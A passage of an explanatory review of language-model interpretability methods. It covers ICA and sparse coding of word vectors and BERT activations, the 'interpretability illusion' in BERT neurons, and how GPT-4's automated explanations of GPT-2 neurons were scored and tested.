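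Many of the labels are simple. Of the 150 components, 54 mainly responded to particular words and 33 to short phrases. ICA's objective may favour such components. Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text a component needs to produce its response, and found that components with higher kurtosis needed less (correlations between −0.41 and −0.50). A component for the word "after" is near zero on almost every token and very large on a few, so its kurtosis is high. A component for a topic that runs through a whole paragraph is moderately active on many tokens, so its kurtosis is lower and ICA is less likely to isolate it.

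Each token has a score on every component, so the method can describe several properties of one occurrence at once. In a sentence about sitting on a grassy bank, the strongest components for "bank" in layer 6 of GPT-2 included ones for places, finance and the letter B. When "bank" later referred to a river bank, the financial components were stronger. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and a bank with accounts and vaults appeared earlier in the text, while the words that identified this one as a river bank came after it.

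### ICA against sparse autoencoders and PCA

Liu and Han then used two tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. One of them, sparse probing, selects the few components that best separate a labelled class of texts, such as world news, and trains a probe on only those components. ICA was competitive with public SAEs in all three models and consistently better than PCA. ICA and PCA use similar numbers of directions from the same space, so the result suggests that choosing directions for their non-Gaussian distributions finds more useful ones than choosing them for high variance.

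The other test, targeted probe perturbation, removes the components most associated with a class and checks whether a probe for that class gets worse while probes for other classes do not. ICA did better than public SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or medium number of components. With larger numbers, the SAEs caught up and sometimes did better. An SAE has many more directions than ICA, so removing the same number removes a smaller share of them. Liu and Han caution that this test is sensitive to its settings and should not be interpreted alone.

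They also compared each ICA component with the most similar SAE direction in the same layer. Most pairs had a moderate cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions align, where 1 means identical). The GPT-2 component for "after" had a similarity of 0.44 with its closest SAE direction, which was also the strongest SAE direction on the same token. Other components had a similarity of about 0.1 with their closest SAE direction, which was inactive on the component's top example. The two methods therefore find some of the same structure, but each misses some of what the other finds.

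Liu and Han present ICA as a first look at a layer, not a replacement for SAEs. Its main limitation is the number of components, which in GPT-2 Small can't exceed 768 per layer. When ICA only works on a layer with fewer components, changes to that layer's activations depend on an approximate reconstruction. They study the residual stream but not the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks, so their components describe what is present at a layer rather than what the layer computes. They leave steering and automatic labelling to later work, and suggest trying versions of ICA that allow more components than dimensions.

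## Sparse coding of word vectors and transformer activations

Unlike PCA and ICA, sparse coding can find more directions than a layer has neurons. It rebuilds each vector from only a few entries in a dictionary, which can have many more entries than the vector has dimensions. The method came from neuroscience and image processing, and researchers used it on word vectors for several years before applying it to transformers.

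### Finding the weights and the dictionary

Let d₁ to d_m be the dictionary's directions and w₁ to w_m the weights for one vector x. Sparse coding looks for the directions and weights that minimise

Σ ( ‖x − (w₁d₁ + … + w_m d_m)‖² + λ(|w₁| + … + |w_m|) ), summed over all vectors x

All the vectors share the same directions, but each vector has its own weights. The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is an L1 penalty on the weights. Researchers also limit the length of the directions, because otherwise doubling every direction and halving every weight would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

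The penalty is needed because a dictionary with more directions than neurons can rebuild the same vector in many ways. In the sentence about Ana's journey, Oslo's vector (0, 3, 3) is three times the cities entry (0, 1, 1). It is also three times the months entry (0, 2, −1) plus three times the person entry (0, −1, 2). The weights add up to 3 using the cities entry alone and 6 using the other two, so the penalty favours describing Oslo simply as a city. The penalty also makes the weight slightly too small. With λ = 0.4, the best weight for the cities entry is 2.9 instead of 3.

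Finding the best weights and directions together is hard, but each is easy to find when the other is fixed. Algorithms therefore alternate. They first keep the dictionary fixed and calculate each vector's weights, then keep the weights fixed and improve the directions. Suppose that each word may use only one entry, and that the cities entry starts out as (0, 1, 0). The best weights are then 2 for Rome and 3 for Oslo. With these weights fixed, the best new entry is

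(2 × (0, 2, 2) + 3 × (0, 3, 3)) / (2² + 3²) = (0, 1, 1)

| Cities entry | Rome, rebuilt | Oslo, rebuilt | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 13 |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 3, 3) | 0 |

One round is enough here because the two vectors point in the same direction. With real data, the algorithm needs many rounds, and the result can depend on the starting dictionary.

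### Sparse word vectors and the word-intrusion test

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) applied sparse coding to four public collections of word vectors. The new vectors were 10 or 20 times as long as the originals (for example, 3,000 entries instead of 300 for the GloVe collection), and between 91% and 98% of their entries were zero. Each GloVe word still had about 270 nonzero entries, only slightly fewer than the 300 in its original vector.

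They mainly wanted better inputs for text classifiers and similar tasks. Across seven tasks, the average score rose from 71.0 to 75.2. They also used word intrusion with human judges to test whether the new dimensions were easier to interpret. Other researchers had introduced this test in 2009 for topic models, and Yamagiwa and colleagues later scored a version of it automatically. A judge sees five words in random order and has to pick the intruder. Four of the words are those with the highest values on a dimension. The intruder ranks in the bottom half on that dimension but in the top 10% on some other dimension. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

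Three judges each saw 100 such sets for the original vectors and 100 for the sparse ones. Their average accuracy was 57% on the original vectors and 71% on the sparse ones. (The paper's text describes these figures as agreement between the judges, but its table gives agreement as 70% and 77%.) The sets covered only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each collection, so the result doesn't show how interpretable a typical dimension is. The test also checks only whether a dimension's top four words belong together, so a dimension could pass and still respond to unrelated words at lower values.

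### Why an ambiguous word's vector is a mixture

A word such as "tie" has several meanings but only one word vector. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) explains why this vector should be close to a weighted sum of the vectors the separate meanings would have.

They start from a simple model of how text arises. Each short stretch of text has a topic, represented by a vector c, and the probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c · v_w), where v_w is the word's vector. From this they derive

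v_w ≈ A × (average vector of the words around w, over all its occurrences)

where the matrix A is the same for every word. Suppose "tie" refers to clothing in 60% of its occurrences and to a drawn match in 40%. The average over all occurrences is then 0.6 times the average for clothing plus 0.4 times the average for matches. Multiplying by A preserves sums of this kind, so

v_tie ≈ 0.6 × v_clothing + 0.4 × v_match

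Arora and colleagues tested the prediction by making artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words and replaced both words in each pair with a single new word throughout the training text. They then compared the new word's vector with the mixture predicted from the vectors of the two original words. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity was 0.90 or 0.91, depending on the kind of word vector. It was still about 0.76 with 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary.

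The formula alone doesn't determine a word's meanings, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. But different words share meanings. The clothing sense of "tie" is related to "shoe" and "jacket", so a single direction could serve all three. Arora and colleagues therefore ran sparse coding on 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia. They used about 2,000 directions, which they call atoms of discourse, and allowed each word at most five of them instead of applying an L1 penalty.

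The words nearest to the five atoms for "tie" concerned clothes, league seasons, goalless matches, electrical wiring and opera singers. The opera singers atom is a mistake, and the researchers report that the algorithm often gets the final atom or two wrong. Allowing more than five atoms mostly added atoms with weights too small to distinguish from noise. When the researchers repeated the procedure from different random starting points, a large fraction of the atoms had a close match in the other run. This is good evidence that most of the atoms come from the word vectors and not from the random start, although around 100 seemed meaningless and they had to exclude them.

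If each word may use only one atom, sparse coding becomes a form of ordinary clustering. Allowing five gives overlapping clusters.

To compare the method with people, Arora and colleagues designed a "police lineup" test. College students described 704 senses of 200 ambiguous words, using eight related words for each sense. For "bat", one sense was "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". The algorithm was given an ambiguous word and 20 of these descriptions, and had to pick out the ones that belonged to the word. When it picked four, 65% of its choices were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native English speakers performed similarly. The atoms alone were too coarse for the task, so the algorithm also used the word's own vector, and the result therefore doesn't test the atoms by themselves.

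### A sparse autoencoder for word vectors in 2017

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the step that calculates the weights with a small trained network. The network, a sparse autoencoder, turned each 300-dimensional word vector into 1,000 activations and rebuilt the vector from them. They trained it on 15,000 common words, once with GloVe vectors and once with vectors from word2vec. The activation function set negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The loss was

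loss = reconstruction error + Σ max(0, mean of h_j − 0.15)² + mean of Σ h_j(1 − h_j)

Here h_j is the activation of unit j, the sums run over all 1,000 units, and the means are over words. The second term penalises any unit whose average activation exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty by having an activation of 0.15 on every word, which would not be sparse. The third term prevents this because it is zero only when every activation is exactly 0 or 1.

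Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, which the SAEs of 2023 would later use. To make the units equally coherent, they had to set the penalty so high that reconstruction suffered. They add that an L1 penalty is the same whether two units are each active for half of the words or one is active for all of them and the other for none.

They ran word-intrusion tests on 300 randomly chosen dimensions for each kind of vector, with three crowdworkers per question and a majority vote.

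| Vectors | Intruder found, GloVe | Intruder found, word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 26% |
| Sparse coding, as in Faruqui and colleagues | 28% | 42% |
| SPINE | 68% | 75% |

The original vectors scored only slightly above chance here, compared with 57% in Faruqui and colleagues' test. Faruqui and colleagues tested only the dimensions with the highest variance, which probably explains part of the difference. SPINE scored much higher than sparse coding, but the comparison favours SPINE because Subramanian and colleagues tuned its settings with an automatic measure of coherence that correlates with human judgements, while Faruqui and colleagues tuned theirs for a word-similarity task.

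The gain in interpretability did not carry over to other tasks. SPINE scored higher than sparse coding on four of seven tasks with GloVe vectors, but on only two of seven with word2vec. With 2,000 or more units, the dimensions became even easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks dropped severely. Subramanian and colleagues point out that a dictionary with one unit for every word would be highly interpretable but do much worse on the tasks. A high interpretability score is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is good.

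### One dictionary for all the layers of BERT

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) extended sparse coding from word vectors to a transformer's activations. They first looked at individual coordinates of BERT-base's layer outputs and found them uninterpretable. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, they expected directions from early layers to persist in later ones. They therefore learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers and called its directions transformer factors.

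The weights could not be negative. For each batch of 200 activation vectors, Yun and colleagues used an algorithm called FISTA to calculate the weights in up to 1,000 steps, then updated the dictionary by one step. They gave common words such as "the" less influence on the update because these words would otherwise have dominated the dictionary. Training took 200,000 rounds, or about two days on one graphics processor.

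To measure how much a factor matters in each layer, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest weights there. Some factors peaked in the early layers, and these usually corresponded to one meaning of a word. For one factor, the strongest examples in layer 0 were uses of "left" as a verb, a direction and other senses, but by layer 4 they all had the sense of leaving. Yun and colleagues checked this on the Brown corpus, which is labelled with parts of speech. A simple classifier that used only this factor's weight in layer 4 distinguished the verb "left" from its other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned for tagging. They found it striking that one factor beat supervised systems, but their classifier also needed labelled examples, and it had to handle only one word.

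Factors that peaked later corresponded to patterns in a phrase or sentence. One responded to measurements with a conversion in parentheses, such as "56 to 64 inches (140 to 160 cm)". None of its 200 strongest examples in layer 4 or layer 6 fitted this description, compared with 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another responded to a series of adjectives, and Yun and colleagues tested it by altering a sentence from an album review.

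| Change to the sentence | Factor's weight in layer 8 |
|---|---|
| None ("full of exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun and sometimes downright silly songs") | 9.5 |
| Other positive adjectives | 9.2 |
| Negative adjectives | 8.2 |
| First adjectives removed | 7.8 |
| Neutral adjectives, such as "natural" and "electronic" | 6.2 |
| Most adjectives replaced by an unknown-word token | 5.3 |
| An unrelated sentence | 0.0 |

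The label fits but is incomplete. Neutral adjectives lowered the weight more than removing adjectives did, so the factor seems to respond partly to the opinionated language of reviews.

The most abstract factors depended on longer stretches of text. For these, Yun and colleagues used LIME, which masks random words, records how the factor's weight changes, and fits a linear model to estimate each word's contribution. One factor responded to repeated text on any subject. Another responded to the opening of a biography, and LIME assigned high importance to the person's name, birth date, family relations and career.

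These checks show what activates a factor, not whether BERT uses it. Yun and colleagues also did not repeat the analysis on an untrained BERT. This control matters because *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that the usual quality measures for SAEs are broadly similar for random and trained transformers. Some interpretable directions may therefore reflect the input text rather than anything the network learned. Factors that only become clear in the later layers are harder to explain this way, but nobody can rule out that explanation without the control.

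### A return to autoencoders

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge connected sparse coding to superposition in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Conjecture is an AI safety company). If a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, and only a few are active at once, sparse coding is a natural way to recover them. The researchers chose an autoencoder with one hidden layer and an L1 penalty because it was among the simplest and easiest to scale of the many available algorithms.

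They first tested whether such an autoencoder finds the right directions or merely ones that rebuild the data well. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known random directions as there were dimensions, with only a few active at a time. They then measured the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one, and averaged the results. To their surprise, the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. But when the penalty was too low, it rebuilt the data well without finding the true directions.

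The results were inconclusive on the MLP activations of a small six-layer language model. Dictionaries of different sizes learned quite different directions, but they should have learned similar ones if each had found the true directions. Sharkey later commented that he suspected the autoencoders needed more training. He also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the dictionary size, which made good settings harder to find. A member of Cunningham and colleagues' team, whose project Sharkey supervised, identified this problem.

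The SAEs of 2023 differ from Yun and colleagues' method mainly in how they calculate the weights. FISTA solves a new optimisation problem for every vector, while a trained encoder needs only one matrix multiplication and a ReLU, so its weights can be less accurate. For example, an encoder might multiply Oslo's vector by each of the four entries in the dictionary for Ana's sentence. It gets 6 for cities, 3 for months and 3 for the person, because the directions overlap. Subtracting 3 and setting negative results to zero leaves the correct weights, 3 for cities and 0 for the rest. For Rome, the same calculation gives cities a weight of 1, although the correct weight is 2.

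The encoder's speed makes it possible to train on far more data, but of the two teams that trained SAEs in 2023, only Bricken and colleagues did so. They used 8 billion vectors, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used 10 to 50 million for each autoencoder, and Yun and colleagues had earlier used about 40 million (the number of rounds times the batch size). Both 2023 teams differed more clearly from the earlier work in that they also changed the model's activations along the learned directions and measured the effect on its output. None of the four earlier works did this. Three of them studied word vectors, which aren't part of a running language model in which one could make such a change.

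### Limited uptake before 2022

The work on word vectors had some follow-up, mostly from researchers interested in particular applications. *Arabic Named Entity Recognition using Word Representations* (2018) includes Faruqui and colleagues' sparse vectors among its representations, and *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) describes SPINE. It is less clear why so few researchers applied the idea to transformers.

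The papers' goals may be part of the answer. Faruqui and colleagues wanted better features for classifiers, Arora and colleagues wanted to separate word senses, and Yun and colleagues offered a visualisation tool to supplement probing. None of them presented sparse coding as the solution to a problem that was holding back the rest of interpretability. Conjecture did, citing new results on superposition from the AI company Anthropic as the reason.

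Sharkey and colleagues write that it was not obvious to them, or to a couple of other researchers they had talked to, that an autoencoder would recover the true directions. Even after succeeding on artificial data, they worried that extracting the directions from a large model might take more compute than training the model. They were seriously considering building models without superposition instead.

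## Describing neurons from their top examples: an illusion in BERT and GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

Sparse coding and ICA find directions but don't label them, so someone has to work out what each one represents. The usual way is to read the passages on which a unit is most active, as Kádár and colleagues did by hand for single neurons and Yun and colleagues did for transformer factors. This assumes that those passages show what the unit represents in general. In 2021, a team at Google tested the assumption on BERT. Two years later, OpenAI automated the procedure for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL and scored the resulting descriptions.

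### One neuron with three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's final layer followed different patterns in different datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. Anyone who looked only at those questions would have called it a neuron for song titles. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

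To find out how common this is, they ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 random samples of Wikipedia and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of its input. They then picked neurons at random and found the ten sentences in a corpus that most activated each one. They did the same for random directions, which mix all 768 neurons.

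Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of the sentences shared. Some sets contained randomly drawn sentences as a control. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
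| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The control shows that the annotators were not just imagining patterns. They found far fewer in random sentences, and those they did find covered about five of the ten sentences, compared with almost seven for neurons. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

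Random directions did as well as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Liu and Han did not make this comparison for their labels of ICA components.

The sample had only five to eight sets of neuron sentences per corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined one type of sentence vector in one layer and looked only informally at layers 2 and 7, where they believe the illusion also occurs.

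### Where the patterns come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow range of English and occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. The second is that sentences with similar content have similar vectors, so the top ten often share a theme because they lie close together in that space.

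An invented layer with two neurons shows how these causes combine. Suppose Quora questions about songs lie near (3, 5) and those about mathematics near (1, 6), while Wikipedia sentences about battles lie near (3, −5) and those about population figures near (1, −6). The first neuron's top sentences are about songs in the Quora data and battles in the Wikipedia data, with activations of about 3 in both. Each set has an obvious theme, but the neuron is only picking out the group in each dataset that happens to lie furthest along its axis.

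To test the second cause, they compared how similar the top sentences were to one another with how similar each was to its nearest neighbours. If the top sentences all come from one neighbourhood, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap averaged 0.026 for neurons and directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are low on a scale from 0 to 1, so neighbourhoods may not explain most of the patterns.

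A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many neurons. In the Quora data, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons, and the 1% of sentences farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places. These sentences do not fully explain the illusion either, because it remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them.

The third cause is annotator error. One annotator noted 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56, so what counts as a pattern depends partly on the annotator.

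They still found evidence of meaningful directions in BERT. They sorted each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In a single corpus, this should happen by chance for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs, but it happened for 23% to 30%. It happened in all four corpora for 1.9% of pairs, which is far more than expected, because four independent corpora would almost never agree by chance. The words with the most such neurons were common ones, such as "can" and "is". Some neurons therefore do track a property across corpora, but a neuron's top ten sentences are a poor way to find it, because they usually have other things in common too.

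Their recommendation is to test any interpretation on several corpora. (The phrase "interpretability illusion" later acquired a second, more technical meaning, for interventions on subspaces, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute that such cases are illusions.)

### GPT-4 as annotator

Bolukbasi and colleagues had studied coordinates of the residual stream. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) studied the MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL and used GPT-4 in place of annotators. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 MLP neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

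The method has three steps. First, GPT-4 reads the excerpts on which a neuron is most active and writes a short explanation. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that it saw the top five of 60,000 excerpts, each 64 tokens long, with the neuron's activation next to every token. Second, another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, reads the explanation and some new text and predicts the activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. Third, the explanation gets a score, the correlation between the predicted activations s and the actual ones a:

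score = Σ (a − mean of a)(s − mean of s) / √( Σ (a − mean of a)² × Σ (s − mean of s)² )

A perfect explanation scores 1, and one whose predictions are unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.

Suppose one explanation of neuron B, from the invented sentence about Ana's journey, is "cities" and another is "cities and months". Suppose also that the simulator predicts 10 for every word that fits the explanation and 0 for the others.

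| Word | Neuron B | Predicted from "cities" | Predicted from "cities and months" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| May | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| reached | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| June | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| **Score** | | **0.40** | **0.91** |

The better explanation clearly scores higher. But suppose the test text never mentions months. Without "May" and "June", the two explanations make the same predictions and both score 0.94. The incomplete explanation then looks excellent, for much the same reason that neuron 221 looked like a neuron for song titles.

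Bills and colleagues also had a causal version of the score. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, give it as

ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) / (change in output with the average activation)

One replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's next-word probabilities change, then does the same with the neuron's average activation on every token. The score is one minus the ratio of the first change to the second, so changes of 0.02 and 0.05 give 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Scoring every neuron this way would have taken a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people tend to prefer higher-scoring explanations.

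### Mostly low scores

Most of the explanations were poor. OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. Atkinson and Feucht report an average score of 0.147 in layer 10. Lee and colleagues got a similar figure, about 0.12, for neurons drawn at random from all the layers, using GPT-4 to explain and the weaker GPT-3.5 to simulate.

Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the model under study got larger. OpenAI suggests that the two trends may be connected, because later layers are harder to explain. Larger explainer models wrote better explanations, but even GPT-4's were worse than human-written ones. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

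The wording of the prompt made little difference with a strong explainer. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and activations with the plain text and a list of the most activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, none of their four new prompts did significantly better than the original.

Low scores could mean that the explanations are bad or that many neurons have no short explanation, for example because they respond to several unrelated concepts. To separate the two, Bills and colleagues looked for directions that are easier to explain. They started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to match the simulation better, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of the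 neurons. So the method can produce high scores for suitable units. But the search selects directions that are simple to explain, and these may play no particular role in the model.

OpenAI also lists limitations that a higher score would not remove. An explanation describes the text on which a neuron is active, but not the neuron's effect on later computation. A neuron that is active on full stops could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. Because the explanation describes only a correlation, even a high-scoring one may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

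### Testing the best explanations

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring explanations. They counted about 1,700 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8 and drew 300 of these at random.

Huang and colleagues' observational test treats an explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and nothing else. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and put them into sentences. They checked these sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the explanation.

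The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that fit their explanations (precision), and their explanations fit 50% of the text that activated them (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". A neuron for four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003".

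How can an explanation score 0.8 and still be wrong this often? Huang and colleagues point to the text used for scoring, five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the excerpts. If it occurs in 0.1% of the corpus, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is

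1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score. Writing sentences about 2001 on purpose exposes the mistake at once.

The test is stricter than OpenAI's claim that the explanations account for most of these neurons' *top-activating* behaviour. Huang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its activation is above zero, so some of the apparent errors may be weak activations that the explanation was never meant to cover. They also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original score, but they tested only neurons that scored between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful score might show little correlation within such a narrow range. The calendar examples are harder to excuse, because "days of the week" is the wrong description for a neuron that responds to Wednesday and not to Thursday.

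### Exchanging activations between prompts

In their second test, Huang and colleagues check whether the model uses each neuron as its explanation suggests. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. This edit, called an interchange intervention, uses only activations that the model produces on real text, so it avoids some of the problems of setting a neuron to zero.

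They chose tasks for a few common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, that together cover about 80,000 of the explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. They then exchanged the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the output changed as expected. For comparison, they also chose neurons at random, or by how closely the neurons' activations followed the relevant words.

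Choosing neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. The neurons chosen this way for numbers did somewhat better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations followed the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect.

The neurons in this layer therefore carry the concepts. Simple statistics on their activations identify the relevant neurons and the explanations do not, so part of the failure lies with the explanations rather than the neurons. But 20% of a layer is still 1,280 neurons, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which exchanging a single neuron's activation changed the answer. They take this as a sign that individual neurons are the wrong unit. Single neurons, such as the number units in Lakretz and colleagues' LSTM, have had strong effects elsewhere,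 so the conclusion may hold for these tasks but not for every concept.

Huang and colleagues also question whether ordinary language is precise enough to explain neurons. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to". One describes a neuron as responding to "pizza and related food items", which could include all Italian food or just pizza ingredients. Such vague explanations are hard to prove wrong, and they suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

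### Looking beyond the top examples

The most direct response is to show the explainer examples from the whole range of activations. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, compared explanations written from the top examples alone with explanations written from a sample of the whole range, using the directions of SAEs trained on GPT-2. Explanations from the top examples were too narrow, and those from the whole range scored higher. The latter had some advantage because the test examples also came from the whole range, but a description of a unit should hold over that range.

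EleutherAI also proposed cheaper tests to replace simulation. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and a mixture of passages, then decides which passages activate the unit. The activating passages come from every tenth of the activation range, so weak activations count too. In fuzzing, certain words are marked in each passage, and the model decides whether those words activate the unit. Explaining and scoring 1.5 million directions would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

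These tests are still poor at catching overly broad explanations. Suppose a unit responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" identifies every activating passage, and a few random passages are unlikely to contain "stop" in another context. To look for such errors, EleutherAI asked a language model to write new sentences from an explanation. For a significant fraction of the explanations, these sentences did not activate the unit. The language model may have written poor sentences, but the explanations may also have left out necessary context.

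Work on image models suggests that lower activations matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different from those behind the highest. They describe a neuron as a weighted combination of concepts instead of giving it one label. These percentages may not hold for language models, but if they do, even a perfect description of a neuron's top examples would leave out most of what it does.

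### Training models to explain neurons

Another response is to keep the top examples and improve the explainer. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research lab Transluce, describes all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

Their main improvement was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. For the positive activations of one neuron in the last layer, five candidates ranged from "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, to a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. Scoring so many candidates with a large simulator would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the activations directly. They then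 trained the explainer on the highest-scoring descriptions and had it write 25 candidates per neuron. The procedure cost about $0.046 per neuron, or around $21,000 for the model.

On a sample of neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. This is a large improvement on how GPT-4 compared with people in 2023, but the comparison favours the automatic descriptions because Choi and colleagues used the score to help select them and the simulator was trained on machine-written descriptions. The 0.61 is not comparable with the 0.147 for GPT-2 XL, since the model, the simulator and the mix of test passages all differ. They scored each description on 20 top-activating passages and 5 random ones.

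A better explainer does not solve the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Choi and colleagues combined web text with chat conversations, which protects against the peculiarities of a single corpus, but they still described only each neuron's highest activations. They report that some behaviours they wanted to understand depended on lower activations, which their descriptions might not cover.

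### Evaluation and sparse autoencoders

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, survey how researchers evaluate such descriptions. Some have a model simulate the activations, as Bills and colleagues did. Others check which inputs activate the unit, intervene on it and observe the output, compare the description with a known label, or ask people. The survey lists ten studies that measure the correlation between simulated and actual activations, and only three that intervene on the unit.

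Feldhus and Kopf object that the simulator is an opaque language model, so a high score may reflect either a good description or the simulator's ability to recognise patterns. They consider interventions the most rigorous test, but most automatic measures are still correlational. They call for tests on unfamiliar text, a benchmark of units with agreed descriptions, and research on the explainers themselves, which may be biased towards simple concepts, such as names of cities, over grammatical relations. Some newer methods give each unit several descriptions, which at least allows for neurons with more than one meaning.

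All of this also applies to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Cunningham and colleagues used Bills and colleagues' procedure to describe their SAE directions, and the survey treats the process as the same for neurons and SAE directions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the larger Gemma Scope collection would need tens of millions of explanations, far too many for people to check. If SAE directions respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, a few examples will mislead less often, but a pattern in those examples still needs testing on other text.

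Some SAE directions have no obvious pattern in their input. EleutherAI describes one, in a small open model called Pythia, that was active on prepositions, auxiliary verbs and punctuation marks. Its effect on the output was easy to describe, because it raised the probability of "her", "she" and "herself". When the explainer was given only the activating text, it described the direction as responding to function words and punctuation. When it was also given the words the direction promoted, it added female pronouns to its explanation.

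## Neurons that respond to several things, and the superposition hypothesis

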